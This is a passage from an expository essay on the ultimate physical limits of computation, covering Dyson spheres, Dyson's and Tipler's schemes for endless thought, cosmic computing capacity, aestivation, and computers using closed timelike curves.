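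Slowing down helps because some kinds of reversible hardware lose much less energy when they run slowly. In one of the post's examples, running at 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold, so the ball can have a thousand times the radius and a billion times the volume. It then does about 30 million times as much computing in total. According to the post, planet-sized computers would have to be either reversible or mostly storage.

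### Do nested shells compute more?

The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asked how well a star-powered computer could possibly perform. He starts by removing the problem Dai raised. Devices called optical circulators send light onward along a different path from the one it arrived on, so in principle each shell could pass all its heat outward. Wright then finds that a shell at temperature T around a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T* can erase at most

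r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

bits per second. The last factor is there because starlight already carries some entropy, which the shell has to pass on. The 4/3 comes from the fact that thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a large body at the same temperature. At 300 kelvin, the two corrections raise the simple estimate for the Sun by about a quarter, to 1.7 × 10^47.

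The formula also shows that inner shells don't increase the total number of erasures at the Landauer limit. Suppose a star has a surface temperature of 6,000 kelvin and is surrounded by a shell at 1,000 kelvin and an outer shell at 100 kelvin. The inner shell does about 8 percent of the erasures and the outer shell 92 percent. Without the inner shell, the outer one could do all of them, because the total depends only on the temperatures at which the light arrives and the heat finally leaves. With less efficient engines, extra shells reduce the total. Wright concludes that a Matrioshka brain isn't the best arrangement for computing.

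This conclusion applies to computers close to the Landauer limit. A computer that uses far more energy than that, and the same amount per operation at any temperature, can do more by reusing the energy as it flows outward. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together do about 3.6 times as much computation as the outermost shell alone. Today's chips, which use tens of thousands of times the minimum energy, are in this category. Bradbury's design therefore makes more sense for moderately advanced computers than for ones near the limit.

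Extra material has a similarly weak effect. In Wright's model, the computing rate of a large shell grows with only the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. A shell one centimeter thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about as much material as the Earth contains. A civilization with less material should put its machines close to the star, where the light is intense. Wright therefore expects real Dyson spheres, if there are any, to be small and hot.

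### Searches for waste heat

A computer that runs on starlight has to release the energy it absorbs, because a structure that stored a star's output would soon tear itself apart. A complete shell would therefore hide the star's visible light and glow in the infrared with the same total power. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for this glow. At the temperature of Uranos, the glow would be strongest in the mid-infrared, which astronomers observe best from space.

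Wright lists the main searches for waste heat from Dyson spheres up to 2022. Carrigan made the first thorough one in 2009, using data from the IRAS satellite. Griffith and colleagues used the WISE satellite in 2015 to set limits on such heat from other galaxies, and Suazo and colleagues set the first limits for nearby stars in 2022. In 2024, Suazo's group searched about five million stars and reported seven candidates, all red dwarfs with unexpectedly strong infrared light. Other astronomers soon found radio sources very close on the sky to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty background galaxies produced the extra infrared.

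Extra infrared light alone doesn't prove that a star has a machine around it, because dust looks much the same. These searches could also miss very large computers, because they look for structures that capture a substantial share of a star's light, and a mind that computes almost entirely reversibly wouldn't need that much. Zeus would give off less than a ten-quadrillionth of the Sun's power, at a temperature barely above the background, so all of these searches would have missed it.

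## Dyson's and Tipler's schemes for endless thought

A computer the size of a solar system would eventually run out of energy. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether a mind could still think forever by thinking more and more slowly. He considered an open universe, which expands forever and cools toward absolute zero. He assumed that the known laws of physics are correct and never change, that protons never decay, and that consciousness depends on how a mind is organized rather than on what it is made of. A mind that had to be flesh and blood would always need warmth and liquid water, so it would die when its galaxy's energy ran out.

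### How finite energy could pay for unlimited thought

Dyson's scheme rests on a scaling rule. Suppose someone copies a mind with every energy halved and keeps the copy at half the absolute temperature. In quantum mechanics, a system's energies determine how fast it changes, so the copy would do everything the original does, but half as fast. Dyson assumed that it would also have the same experiences. He admitted that this was purely theoretical and that no experiment could yet test it.

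Under this rule, subjective time passes at a rate proportional to the mind's temperature θ. Dyson counted it in "moments of consciousness", each of which lasts about a second for a person at 300 kelvin. A person gives off about 200 watts of heat, or roughly 10^23 bits of entropy per moment. If Q is the number of bits per moment, each moment uses energy proportional to Qθ, and the mind needs power proportional to Qθ². At half the temperature, moments come half as often and each uses half as much energy, so the mind needs a quarter of the power.

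Suppose a mind uses half its energy store on a thousand years of subjective time. It then cools to half its temperature, where another thousand years takes only a quarter of the original store. After it halves its temperature again, the next thousand takes an eighth, and so on. Because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, the mind never empties its store, and it lives through infinitely many of these periods.

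The mind has trouble getting rid of its heat. Dyson showed that as the temperature θ drops, the power a given number of electrons can radiate falls at least as fast as θ³, while the mind's heat output falls only as θ². Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Its power use therefore has a minimum, which a finite store of energy can't supply forever.

Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate between bursts of thought while its radiator keeps working. In the example, the mind produces half as much heat in each period as in the one before, but its radiator has only an eighth of the power, so shedding the heat takes four times as long. The thinking takes only twice as long, so the share of time the mind spends awake halves from one period to the next.

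In Dyson's own version, the temperature and the share of time the mind is awake both fall smoothly, in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. Total subjective time is then the integral of t^(−2α), and total energy is the integral of t^(−3α). If α is between 1/3 and 1/2, subjective time is infinite but energy is finite. Dyson chose 3/8, so when the universe is 256 times its present age, the mind runs at an eighth of its original temperature and is awake an eighth of the time. On average it thinks 1/64 as fast and uses 1/512 of the power.

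With this choice, a society uses about 8 percent less energy during each doubling of the universe's age than during the last, but does about 19 percent more thinking. The energy it needs for all future doublings adds up to about 12 times what it uses during the first. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson put the total at 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

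Dyson also wanted memory to keep growing, since a mind with a fixed number of digital memory cells would have to erase its past to make room for anything new. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, an observer could measure the angle to more and more digits. The capacity of such a memory would grow only with the logarithm of time, but without limit.

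### Alarm clocks, cold radiators and full memories

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) accepts the scaling rule for the sake of argument and still concludes that the scheme fails. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, and a clock that runs continuously has a minimum power, for the same reason that a mind does. Krauss and Starkman argue that even a clock that used energy only when it rang would eventually exhaust the energy store. Any clock made from a finite number of particles also eventually breaks, and a sleeping mind can't repair it. Since the sleeps get longer without limit and the clock's expected lifetime doesn't, the mind eventually fails to wake up.

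The radiator stops working too. A physical object can lose energy only in discrete steps, and once the typical thermal energy is much smaller than the smallest step, the object radiates exponentially less than Dyson's formula allows. To keep cooling, the radiator would have to keep growing as the universe expands.

Reversible computing reduces the heat, but a finite memory has a finite number of states. A mind that never erased anything would eventually only rearrange old data, which Krauss and Starkman don't count as life. If it did erase data, it would give off heat and end each computation in a lower energy state than before. Infinitely many computations would therefore need infinitely many successively lower energy states, which no finite system has.

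According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument survives if the mind is analog instead of digital. This reasonably answers the objection about memory, provided that the mind can keep growing. The Bekenstein bound rises with a system's radius, so a mind that expanded with the universe could gain new states indefinitely. However, an analog mind would still face the alarm clock problem.

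The mind also could not replenish its energy forever. Krauss and Starkman compare several ways of collecting energy in an expanding universe, including machines that attract matter by gravity and black holes that absorb radiation. Each source thins out so fast that the total collected is finite, even if the universe contains infinite energy.

### Dark energy sets a lowest temperature

In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, not slowing down as Dyson had assumed. They call the unknown cause dark energy. If its density never changes, it is a cosmological constant, and every observer ends up inside an event horizon about 18 billion light-years away. After 150 billion years, the expansion will have stretched light from beyond our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of about 5,000, and after a little over two trillion years nobody here could detect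 it.

The cosmological horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole's horizon does. Its temperature is about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, and a mind can't cool below that without using energy for refrigeration. The radiation can't power the mind, because cooling an object takes more energy than one can recover as the radiation warms it again.

This means the geometric series can't continue indefinitely. A mind that starts at 300 kelvin can halve its temperature about 106 times before it reaches the minimum. After that, each thousand years of thought uses as much energy as the last, so any finite store eventually runs out. At the minimum temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy would then power about 10^39 years of one person's experience, based on Dyson's estimate of the entropy in a moment of human consciousness.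 *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson himself for the point that his scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

### What the universe could have computed so far

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated the maximum number of operations the universe could have performed in the past, rather than in the future. He applied the Margolus-Levitin limit to the energy of all the matter near enough for its light to have reached us since the Big Bang, then multiplied by the age of the universe. Up to small numerical factors, the result is (t/t_P)², or about 10^120 operations, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds.

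To estimate the memory capacity, Lloyd again imagined turning all the matter into radiation, which could hold about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to about 10^120 bits, though he says a reliable figure requires a quantum theory of gravity.

Lloyd counts operations as he did for the laptop, so nearly all of them are particles moving and colliding. His total is therefore an upper limit on what a computer made from all that matter could have done since the Big Bang, and a lower limit on the number of operations needed to simulate the universe in full detail. He considers it more controversial to say that the universe has actually computed that much. He estimates, deliberately high, that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations.

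The total quadruples each time the age of the universe doubles, partly because more matter comes into view. This growth can't continue under a cosmological constant, since the horizon stops any more matter from coming within reach.

### Whether it pays to wait for the cold

If the amount of future thought is finite, a civilization might still increase it by choosing when to use its energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that we may see no aliens because advanced civilizations gathered their resources long ago and went to sleep until the universe is colder. The paper calls this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season.

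The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, and the background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvin today to the minimum set by dark energy in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could erase more bits then than the mass of the whole observable universe could today.

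The practical gain is much smaller, because in the extreme case a civilization the size of a supercluster would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to leave. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to work at 10^−8 kelvin, below which quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The background reaches this temperature in about 270 billion years, when the gain is a factor of about 300 million. A supercluster's ordinary matter could power such a civilization, at the output of one large power plant, for 5.7 × 10^44 years.

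One objection to Dyson's scheme, from Krauss and Starkman, is that a cold mind in an open universe would eventually absorb its last photon of background radiation and lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Under a cosmological constant this never happens, because the horizon keeps radiating.

Aestivation can explain the missing aliens only with several further assumptions, for example that civilizations can defend their territory and agree to wait. It also predicts that they would quietly prevent waste. They would lose little to ordinary starlight, since a typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass, but they might want to stop gas from escaping their galaxy or heavy stars from collapsing into black holes.

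Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing under present conditions. A computer with a stock of memory cells that all contain zeros can get rid of an unwanted random bit by swapping it for one of the zeros, which uses up one clean cell at any temperature. Any system that isn't in equilibrium can serve as a stock of this kind, and the universe is full of such systems. For example, if one object is hotter than another, an engine running between them can erase bits until their temperatures are equal, without sending heat into the cosmic background.

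Waiting does help once everything within reach has settled at a single temperature and the cold background is the only place left to put entropy. By a formula Bennett and colleagues derive for this case, if the matter is 10 times as hot as the background, using the temperature difference immediately erases 6.7 units' worth of bits. Waiting until the background is a thousand times colder than the matter gives 992 units. A civilization that starts early and keeps working as the background cools gets hardly anything after the first 6.7. But even at this stage, it could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use that as a new reservoir. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all accessible matter and used it up.

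Their reply is convincing for a civilization that can do nearly all its computing reversibly. A civilization with cruder computers that radiated their heat into space would still lose by starting early, so the original calculation is correct in that case. But civilizations able to plan trillions of years ahead would presumably have reversible machines. They would also have a reason to seize as much matter as possible now, which makes it harder to explain why nobody has seen them.

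### Infinitely many thoughts before the end

Dyson saw almost no hope for life in a closed universe, which stops expanding and collapses. The background radiation gets hotter as space shrinks, and a mind has to be at least as hot as its surroundings. In his model, the temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left. A mind would need infinite energy to last until the end, yet would experience only a finite amount of subjective time. The only escape he could think of was to break the universe open so that part of it kept expanding, and he didn't know whether that was possible.

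Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, read Dyson's paper and looked for a way to survive the collapse. Dyson's universe shrinks equally in all directions, so its radiation is equally hot everywhere and can't drive an engine. Tipler instead considered a universe that shrinks unevenly. If space contracts to half its size in one direction and stretches to double in another, light traveling in the first direction becomes four times as hot as light traveling in the second. An ideal engine working between the two could turn three-quarters of the heat it takes in into useful work. As the collapse gets more violent, the supply of energy grows without limit.

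This matters because an ordinary collapse isn't enough. Lloyd calculated that a uniform, radiation-filled universe allows only finitely many operations before the end, although its energy becomes infinite. For the number of operations to be infinite, the energy in a given portion of the universe must grow at least as fast as 1/τ, where τ is the time left before the end. In the standard equations for a very uneven collapse, the energy of the unevenness grows at exactly this rate, though it's unclear how much of it a mind could extract.

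At that rate, a mind can have the same number of thoughts each time the remaining time halves. If it has a billion thoughts between one second and half a second before the end, it can have another billion in the next quarter of a second, a billion more in the eighth of a second after that, and so on. Dyson's mind has unlimited time and finite energy, and Tipler's has the reverse.

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, defines what it means for life to continue forever. Information processing must continue along at least one path all the way to the end of time, the total amount processed must be infinite, and the amount stored must be able to grow without limit. Together with his other writings, this gives a demanding list of requirements:

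- Space is finite, and the universe eventually collapses.
- No event horizons form, so all parts of the universe can exchange signals until the end.
- Life spreads through the whole universe beforehand and steers the collapse.
- A mind is a computer program, and it can run on whatever still exists at unlimited temperatures.
- Known physics continues to hold however small the universe becomes.

The second requirement gives the theory its name. In Dyson's simple closed universe, light gets around exactly once between the Big Bang and the final collapse, so by the end most regions can no longer communicate. In the universe described in Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), light gets around infinitely many times before the end, and each circuit could count as one tick of a clock. Roger Penrose devised a way of adding a boundary to space-time in which two endless paths lead to the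 same boundary point if exactly the same events can influence them. Without horizons, every event can influence every path, so the whole end of the universe is a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.

Tipler describes the Omega Point as a God "transcendent to spacetime". In a technical sense the point lies outside space-time, because it is part of a boundary added to space-time and not a place or a moment in the universe. But no thinking happens there, because every thought occurs at some time before the end, when the mind has had only finitely many thoughts and has a finite memory. Similarly, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no last member, and adding a symbol for infinity doesn't give it one. Even if the theory is entirely right, the mind it describes keeps growing inside space-time and never becomes an infinite mind beyond it.

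### Tipler's proof and his predictions

A collapse without horizons is extremely hard to arrange. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* gives a mathematical example, but it requires a material with negative pressure. The later in the collapse this material begins to dominate, the more of it there must be, without limit. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, cites results showing that collapses of the kind he needs are chaotic and that removing the horizons would take infinitely many separate adjustments. A closed universe picked at random has zero probability of ending in a single point.

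Tipler takes this as evidence that somebody must make the adjustments. He sets out his argument in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan (2024). If black holes evaporated completely, they would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. So the universe must end before any of them finishes evaporating. If there were horizons at the end, the Bekenstein bound would force the entropy of the universe toward zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So the universe must end without horizons, and intelligent life must survive to remove them.

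Many physicists would reject the first step. If the information comes out in the radiation, as Lloyd and others expect, black holes can evaporate completely and the universe doesn't have to end. The last step is also weak. If a set of premises implies that life must make infinitely many perfect adjustments, it's more reasonable to doubt the premises than to conclude that life will succeed.

In his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler made predictions that astronomers and particle physicists could check. Clark lists several in a mailing-list post, *Re: Tipler's Conjectures* (2001). The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) also reports Tipler's prediction for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass.

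| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The universe is closed and will collapse | Space is too close to flat for anyone to tell whether it is closed, and the expansion is accelerating |
| The Hubble constant, which measures the expansion rate, is at most 45 | Most measurements fall between 67 and 74 |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of about 220 GeV, give or take 20 | Experiments at CERN found it in 2012 at about 125 GeV |

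Tipler had also expected a period of acceleration, but during the collapse. He told Horgan that "most of my predictions were wrong" because of this, and called it the worst mistake of his life. He now thinks life needs the present acceleration to spread through the universe. He also says he has built an instrument, with money from the investor Peter Thiel, and detected an unusual form of background radiation that his theory predicts, but he mentions no independent confirmation.

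The expansion would still have to reverse. Tipler's *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) suggests that dark energy is what remains after the negative energy of the Higgs field almost cancels a positive cosmological constant. A process that destroys particles of matter could complete the cancellation and stop the acceleration. But Tipler assumes that the cancellation would be exact, and nobody has observed such a process.

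The failed predictions count against the original version of the theory. The later version is harder to test because it depends on how matter and gravity behave under conditions far beyond any experiment. Tipler says nearly all the computing would happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10^−35 meters. The Fourmilab website's sceptical notes on his book quote a passage in which the crucial storage of information begins 10^(−10^10) seconds before the end. Written as a decimal, that number has about ten billion zeros after the point, while the Planck time has only 43. Lloyd thinks quantum gravity sets a maximum energy density, which would make the number of operations finite even in an uneven collapse. Beenakker notes that most cosmologists would also cite the expansion rate as a reason to think the universe's total computing capacity is finite.

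### If dark energy is weakening

All these conclusions depend on what dark energy does in the future. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) described a confusing number of incompatible models, some with dark energy that changes over time, and called most of them dead ends for life. In March 2025, the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported evidence that dark energy is weakening. DESI's data alone are compatible with a cosmological constant, meaning dark energy that doesn't change. The evidence for weakening appears when researchers combine these data with measurements of the background radiation and of exploding stars. Its strength ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars they used, which is below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

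If dark energy fades to nothing, the minimum temperature can fall toward zero, as Dyson's scheme requires, because the horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate and the expansion slows. The energy needed for a thought could then keep falling forever. But the problems with alarm clocks, radiators and finite memories would remain, since they don't depend on a cosmological constant. Krauss and Starkman also considered dark energy that thins out over time. If it thins slowly, the expansion keeps accelerating and a civilization can reach only a finite part of the universe. If it thins quickly, infinite energy may come into view, but a civilization could collect only a finite amount of it.

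Sandberg and colleagues point out that if a civilization benefits from waiting, a minimum temperature gives it a reason to wake up eventually. Without that minimum, it would always do better to wait a little longer, and might never use its energy.

Dark energy could also weaken so far that it begins to pull the universe together. In 2025, the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model of this kind to recent data, including DESI's. In their best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now. The background radiation would have cooled by less than half when the expansion stopped, so Dyson's mind would gain almost nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. It would also have only a finite time over which to spread its thoughts.

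Such a collapse would satisfy only one of Tipler's requirements. It doesn't imply that space is finite, because negative dark energy makes an infinite universe collapse too. If space is finite, measurements of its flatness imply that it is many times larger than the part we can observe. Light that set out today couldn't get around it in 20 billion years, so no civilization could spread through the whole universe in time to steer the collapse.

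The collapse is a long extrapolation from galaxy maps, which show how the universe expanded in the past. The data that fit a collapse in 20 billion years also fit models in which dark energy weakens for a while, then levels off and drives the expansion forever.

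## Computers that send information back in time

Dyson and Tipler looked for ways to give a mind endless time or endless energy. A mind that could send information into its own past might need neither, because it could get an answer without working it out. Its hardware would still have to obey Lloyd's limits on speed and memory. But those limits don't determine how many steps a problem takes, and sending information back could greatly reduce that number.

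### Paths into the past

A closed timelike curve is a path that leads into the past without outrunning light. A traveler can reach only events that light leaving the same place and time could also reach. In flat space-time, these events all lie in the same overall direction, toward the future, but gravity tilts that direction. Around some rapidly rotating masses, it tilts so far that a traveler could circle the mass, always moving toward the local future, and arrive before leaving.

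In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel published a solution of Einstein's equations in which the whole universe rotates and contains closed timelike curves, paths that loop back into their own past. Our universe hardly seems to rotate. Roy Kerr's solution for a rotating black hole also contains these curves, but only behind the event horizon. In 1974, years before his work on the Omega Point, Tipler found them around an extremely dense, infinitely long spinning cylinder. Richard Gott later found them around moving cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of concentrated energy.

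### Deutsch's consistency rule

Sending information back in time seems to allow contradictions. Suppose a circuit passes a bit through a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and sends the result back in time to become the gate's input. If the input is 0, the output is 1, but the output is also the input, so the input must be 1. An input of 1 leads to a similar contradiction. This is a one-bit version of the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveler prevents her own birth.

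Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, avoided the contradiction by requiring the state that enters the loop to equal the state that leaves it, and allowing that state to be a mixture of possibilities. If the bit has probability p of being 1 when it reaches the gate, it has probability 1 − p of being 1 afterwards. The two must be equal, so p is 1/2, which is an even mixture of 0 and 1. Several quantum states meet the condition, but measuring the bit in any of them gives 0 and 1 equally often.

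By the same rule, the time traveler is born with probability 1/2, and if she is born, she goes back and prevents her birth. Deutsch preferred to describe this with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possibility happens in some universe. In this description, she prevents her birth in a different universe from the one she was born in.

Deutsch proved that any finite system has at least one consistent state. One way to find such a state is to start with any state, apply the loop's rule N times, and average all the states along the way. Applying the rule to this average only removes the first state and adds a new one at the end, which changes the average very little when N is large and not at all in the limit. In the NOT loop, the states alternate between 0 and 1, so their average approaches an equal mix of the two.

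Moravec (1991), in *Time Travel and Computing*, considered how such a circuit might behave physically. He imagined a component called a negative time delay, which outputs a signal a moment before receiving it. If horizontally and vertically polarized light represented 0 and 1, he expected the NOT loop to fill with unpolarized light, which the gate leaves unchanged. If 0 and 1 were instead light waves exactly out of step, he expected them to cancel, so the circuit would never light up.

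### How a loop could find an answer

A loop that carries more than one bit could do something useful. Suppose it carries three bits, representing a number from 0 to 7, and a circuit tests whether the number solves some problem. If it does, the circuit sends the number back unchanged. Otherwise the circuit adds 1, with 7 becoming 0, and sends back the result.

Suppose 5 is the only correct answer. The circuit could produce a 6 only by adding 1 to 5, but it leaves 5 unchanged, so 6 has probability zero in any consistent state. A 7 could come only from a 6, so its probability is zero too, and the same goes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Only 5 is left, so anyone who reads the number will find the correct answer, even though the circuit has tested just one candidate.

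If 2 and 5 are both correct, any mixture of them is consistent, and the user gets one or the other. If no number is correct, the only consistent state contains all eight in equal parts. The user then gets a random number, tests it, and learns that the problem has no solution because the number fails.

Without the loop, a computer following the same rule might have to add 1 seven times before it reached 5. For a 256-bit key, it might need about 10^77 additions, too many even for Lloyd's ultimate laptop, while the circuit with the loop would test only one key.

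Deutsch's rule applies to everything that happens around the loop at once, and any history in which a wrong number goes round contradicts itself. If the rule were a law of nature, physics would rule out a wrong answer just as it rules out a perpetual motion machine. The machine would therefore produce a correct answer without any of its parts carrying out this search.

Deutsch considered this a much more serious paradox than the grandfather paradox. In his example, a time traveler shows a mathematician the proof of a theorem. The mathematician publishes it, and the traveler learns it from the publication before setting out. The story is consistent, but nobody ever thought of the proof. Deutsch holds that knowledge can come into existence only through evolution or rational thought, so he looked for a way to exclude such cases. He proposed that when several states are consistent, the one with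 the greatest entropy occurs. This rule doesn't help in the search, where the correct answer can be the only consistent state. Ralph (2010), in *Quantum Mechanics in the Presence of Time Machines*, argues that a geometric derivation of Deutsch's solutions determines which state occurs.

### Problems that need little memory

In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) allow only short computations inside the time loop, so any speed-up has to come from the consistency rule. They don't count it as a speed-up if a computer works for a trillion years and then sends the answer back to the start, because somebody would still have to run the computer for a trillion years.

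Even so, they proved that a computer with a Deutsch loop could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether White can force a win at Go within a set number of moves, on boards of any size. The number of possible games is enormous, but a computer that examines them one at a time only has to store the current one.

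To solve such a problem, the loop carries a snapshot of an ordinary computer's memory, together with one extra bit for the answer. The circuit treats them as follows:

- If the snapshot shows an unfinished computation, the circuit advances it by one step and leaves the answer bit alone.
- If the snapshot shows a finished computation, the circuit sets the answer bit to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and resets the snapshot to the beginning.

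Suppose the true answer is yes. A built-in clock guarantees that every snapshot eventually reaches an end. If a snapshot's answer bit is 0, the circuit changes it to 1 when the computation finishes, and the bit never returns to 0. In any consistent state, 0 therefore has probability zero. The only consistent state is an even mixture of all the steps of the computation, each with the answer bit at 1. A user who looks at the loop sees a random step of the computation, and the answer bit is always correct.

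A loop can't do more than this, because an ordinary computer can simulate it with a similar amount of memory. The computer starts with any contents and applies the circuit's rule as many times as there are possible contents. By then it must have entered a repeating cycle, and all the contents on a cycle give the right answer.

The proof is harder for quantum computers, because writing out a quantum state can take exponentially many numbers. Aaronson and Watrous use a weighted version of Deutsch's average to find a consistent state, and show that an ordinary computer can work out the numbers it needs without storing them all at once. So a quantum computer with a loop is no more powerful than a classical one with a loop.

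Such a machine would be useful to a self-improving mind. Moravec points out that finding the best arrangement of logic gates or the fastest program for a given task is a hard search problem, so the solutions could make the machine that finds them more powerful. A loop could also find the 400-bit rules that would take Özkural's blind learner up to 10^120 trials, if each candidate were quick to test. The mind would still need experiments, because the circuit could check a theory only against data the mind already had.

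### Loops with no size limit

*Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) examines loops that could carry any amount of information. Some of these loops have no consistent state. For example, if the circuit always adds 1 and the numbers never return to 0, every number eventually drops out, as the wrong answers do in the search. Loops that do have consistent states could solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No ordinary program can do this in every case.

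The loop carries a record of the program's first few steps. If the record shows the program stopping, the circuit leaves it unchanged. If the record is correct but unfinished, the circuit either adds the next step or resets the record to blank, with equal probability. If the record contains a mistake, the circuit resets it to blank.

If the program stops after a thousand steps, the complete record is the only consistent state, because every other record keeps changing until it becomes the complete one. If the program never stops, the circuit sends half of all records back to the beginning on each trip, so the blank record has probability 1/2, the record of one step 1/4, the record of two steps 1/8, and so on. A user who finds an unfinished record, however short, knows that the program runs forever, because a program that stops can only produce the complete record.

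A computer with a loop of this kind could solve every problem that an ordinary computer could solve if it could look up the answer to any halting question. Aaronson and colleagues proved that it could solve no others, and that quantum computers again have no advantage.

Moravec had concluded in 1991 that infinite problems would stay "hopelessly out of reach", because a finite circuit can examine only numbers up to a certain size. The later result is consistent with his conclusion, because it requires a loop of unlimited size. If a program stops after 10^100 steps, the loop has to carry a record of all of them, far more than the 10^90 bits that Lloyd estimated for all the matter in the observable universe. Once the loop has a maximum size, a program that stops too late looks the same as one that never stops, and the loop can solve only problems in PSPACE.

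### Noise and broken hardware

Deutsch noticed that small errors build up in a loop that searches. Suppose that on each trip, noise has a 1 percent chance of replacing the number with a random one. By his formula, the three-bit search would still give the right answer about 97 percent of the time, while a 20-bit search would give it only about once in 10,500 tries. That is a hundred times better than guessing, but an n-bit search is reliable only if the error rate is well below 1 in 2^n.

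Aaronson and Watrous think this is manageable. They credit the physicist Dave Bacon with observing that standard error correction can make the errors exponentially rare even if every gate is slightly unreliable. Bacon had earlier shown, in *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves*, that computers with loops could solve NP-complete problems, a large family of hard search problems, with a reasonable number of gates.

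Broken hardware is harder to rule out. Deutsch's rule applies to everything physical in the loop, including the computer if it travels around too. A computer with melted circuits could go around forever without changing, which is consistent but answers no question. Engineers normally make such failures very rare, but their experience comes from a world without loops, where being consistent doesn't make a failure more likely. Deutsch's preference for the state with the greatest entropy would probably increase the risk, because there are far more ways for a computer to be broken than to work.

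Aaronson and colleagues regard this as an open question about physics. If a loop acted directly on the most basic constituents of matter, there might be no lower level at which a failure could occur. But if every reliable memory needs many physical parts for each bit, there might always be a meaningless way for the loop to be consistent.

### Keeping only the consistent runs

Lloyd and four colleagues proposed a different rule in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (2010). In their model, a loop behaves as if someone ran an experiment many times and kept only the runs in which the loop's final contents matched its initial contents. Physicists call this post-selection. In the three-bit search, the loop would start with a random number, and only runs that started with 5 would be kept.

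The model handles the NOT loop less well than Deutsch's. A perfect NOT gate never returns the bit it received, so no run survives and the outcome is undefined. If the gate fails once in a million times, only the runs in which it fails survive, so a user would see it fail every time. Likewise, something would always go wrong for a time traveler who tried to prevent her own birth.

Post-selected loops are probably less powerful than Deutsch's. A quantum computer with a post-selected loop of limited size could solve problems in a class called PP, which includes deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of possibilities meet some condition. PP covers the searches described above, but computer scientists think it probably doesn't cover all of PSPACE. A classical computer with such a loop would probably be weaker still.

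With no size limit, if every run has to finish, the loop can't solve anything that an ordinary computer couldn't solve eventually. But if runs that never finish don't count, a short procedure solves the halting problem. In 1 percent of runs, the machine stops at once and outputs no. In the rest, it runs the program being tested and outputs yes if that program stops. Among the runs that finish, 99 percent output yes if the program stops, and all of them output no if it doesn't.

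### Whether the answer fits the question

Bennett, Leung and colleagues (2009), in *Can closed timelike curves or nonlinear quantum mechanics improve quantum state discrimination*, argue that the speed-up from Deutsch's loops rests on a mistake about linearity. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, so a machine that works for each possible input also works when someone chooses the input at random. Deutsch's theory isn't linear, because the state of the loop depends on the input as a whole. A machine could therefore work for every definite input and still fail when the input is a mixture.

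Suppose a referee tosses a coin to choose between two three-bit searches, one with the answer 2 and the other with the answer 5. Under Deutsch's rule, the loop has a single consistent state for the whole mixture, whichever way the coin lands. The circuit leaves a 2 or a 5 alone half of the time and adds 1 to it the other half. The consistent state then contains 2 and 5 with probability 1/5 each and the other six numbers with probability 1/10 each, so when the coin picks the search for 2, the loop supplies a 2 only a fifth of the time. With longer numbers, the loop is about twice as likely to be right as a random guess, which is too small an improvement to be useful.

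Bennett and colleagues accept that Aaronson and Watrous's proof is correct under its own definition, which requires the right answer for each definite input. But they think this definition describes a user whose choice of question has been fixed since the beginning of time. They would require the machine to work for any random choice of input, and they don't know whether a time loop would then make an ordinary quantum computer more powerful.

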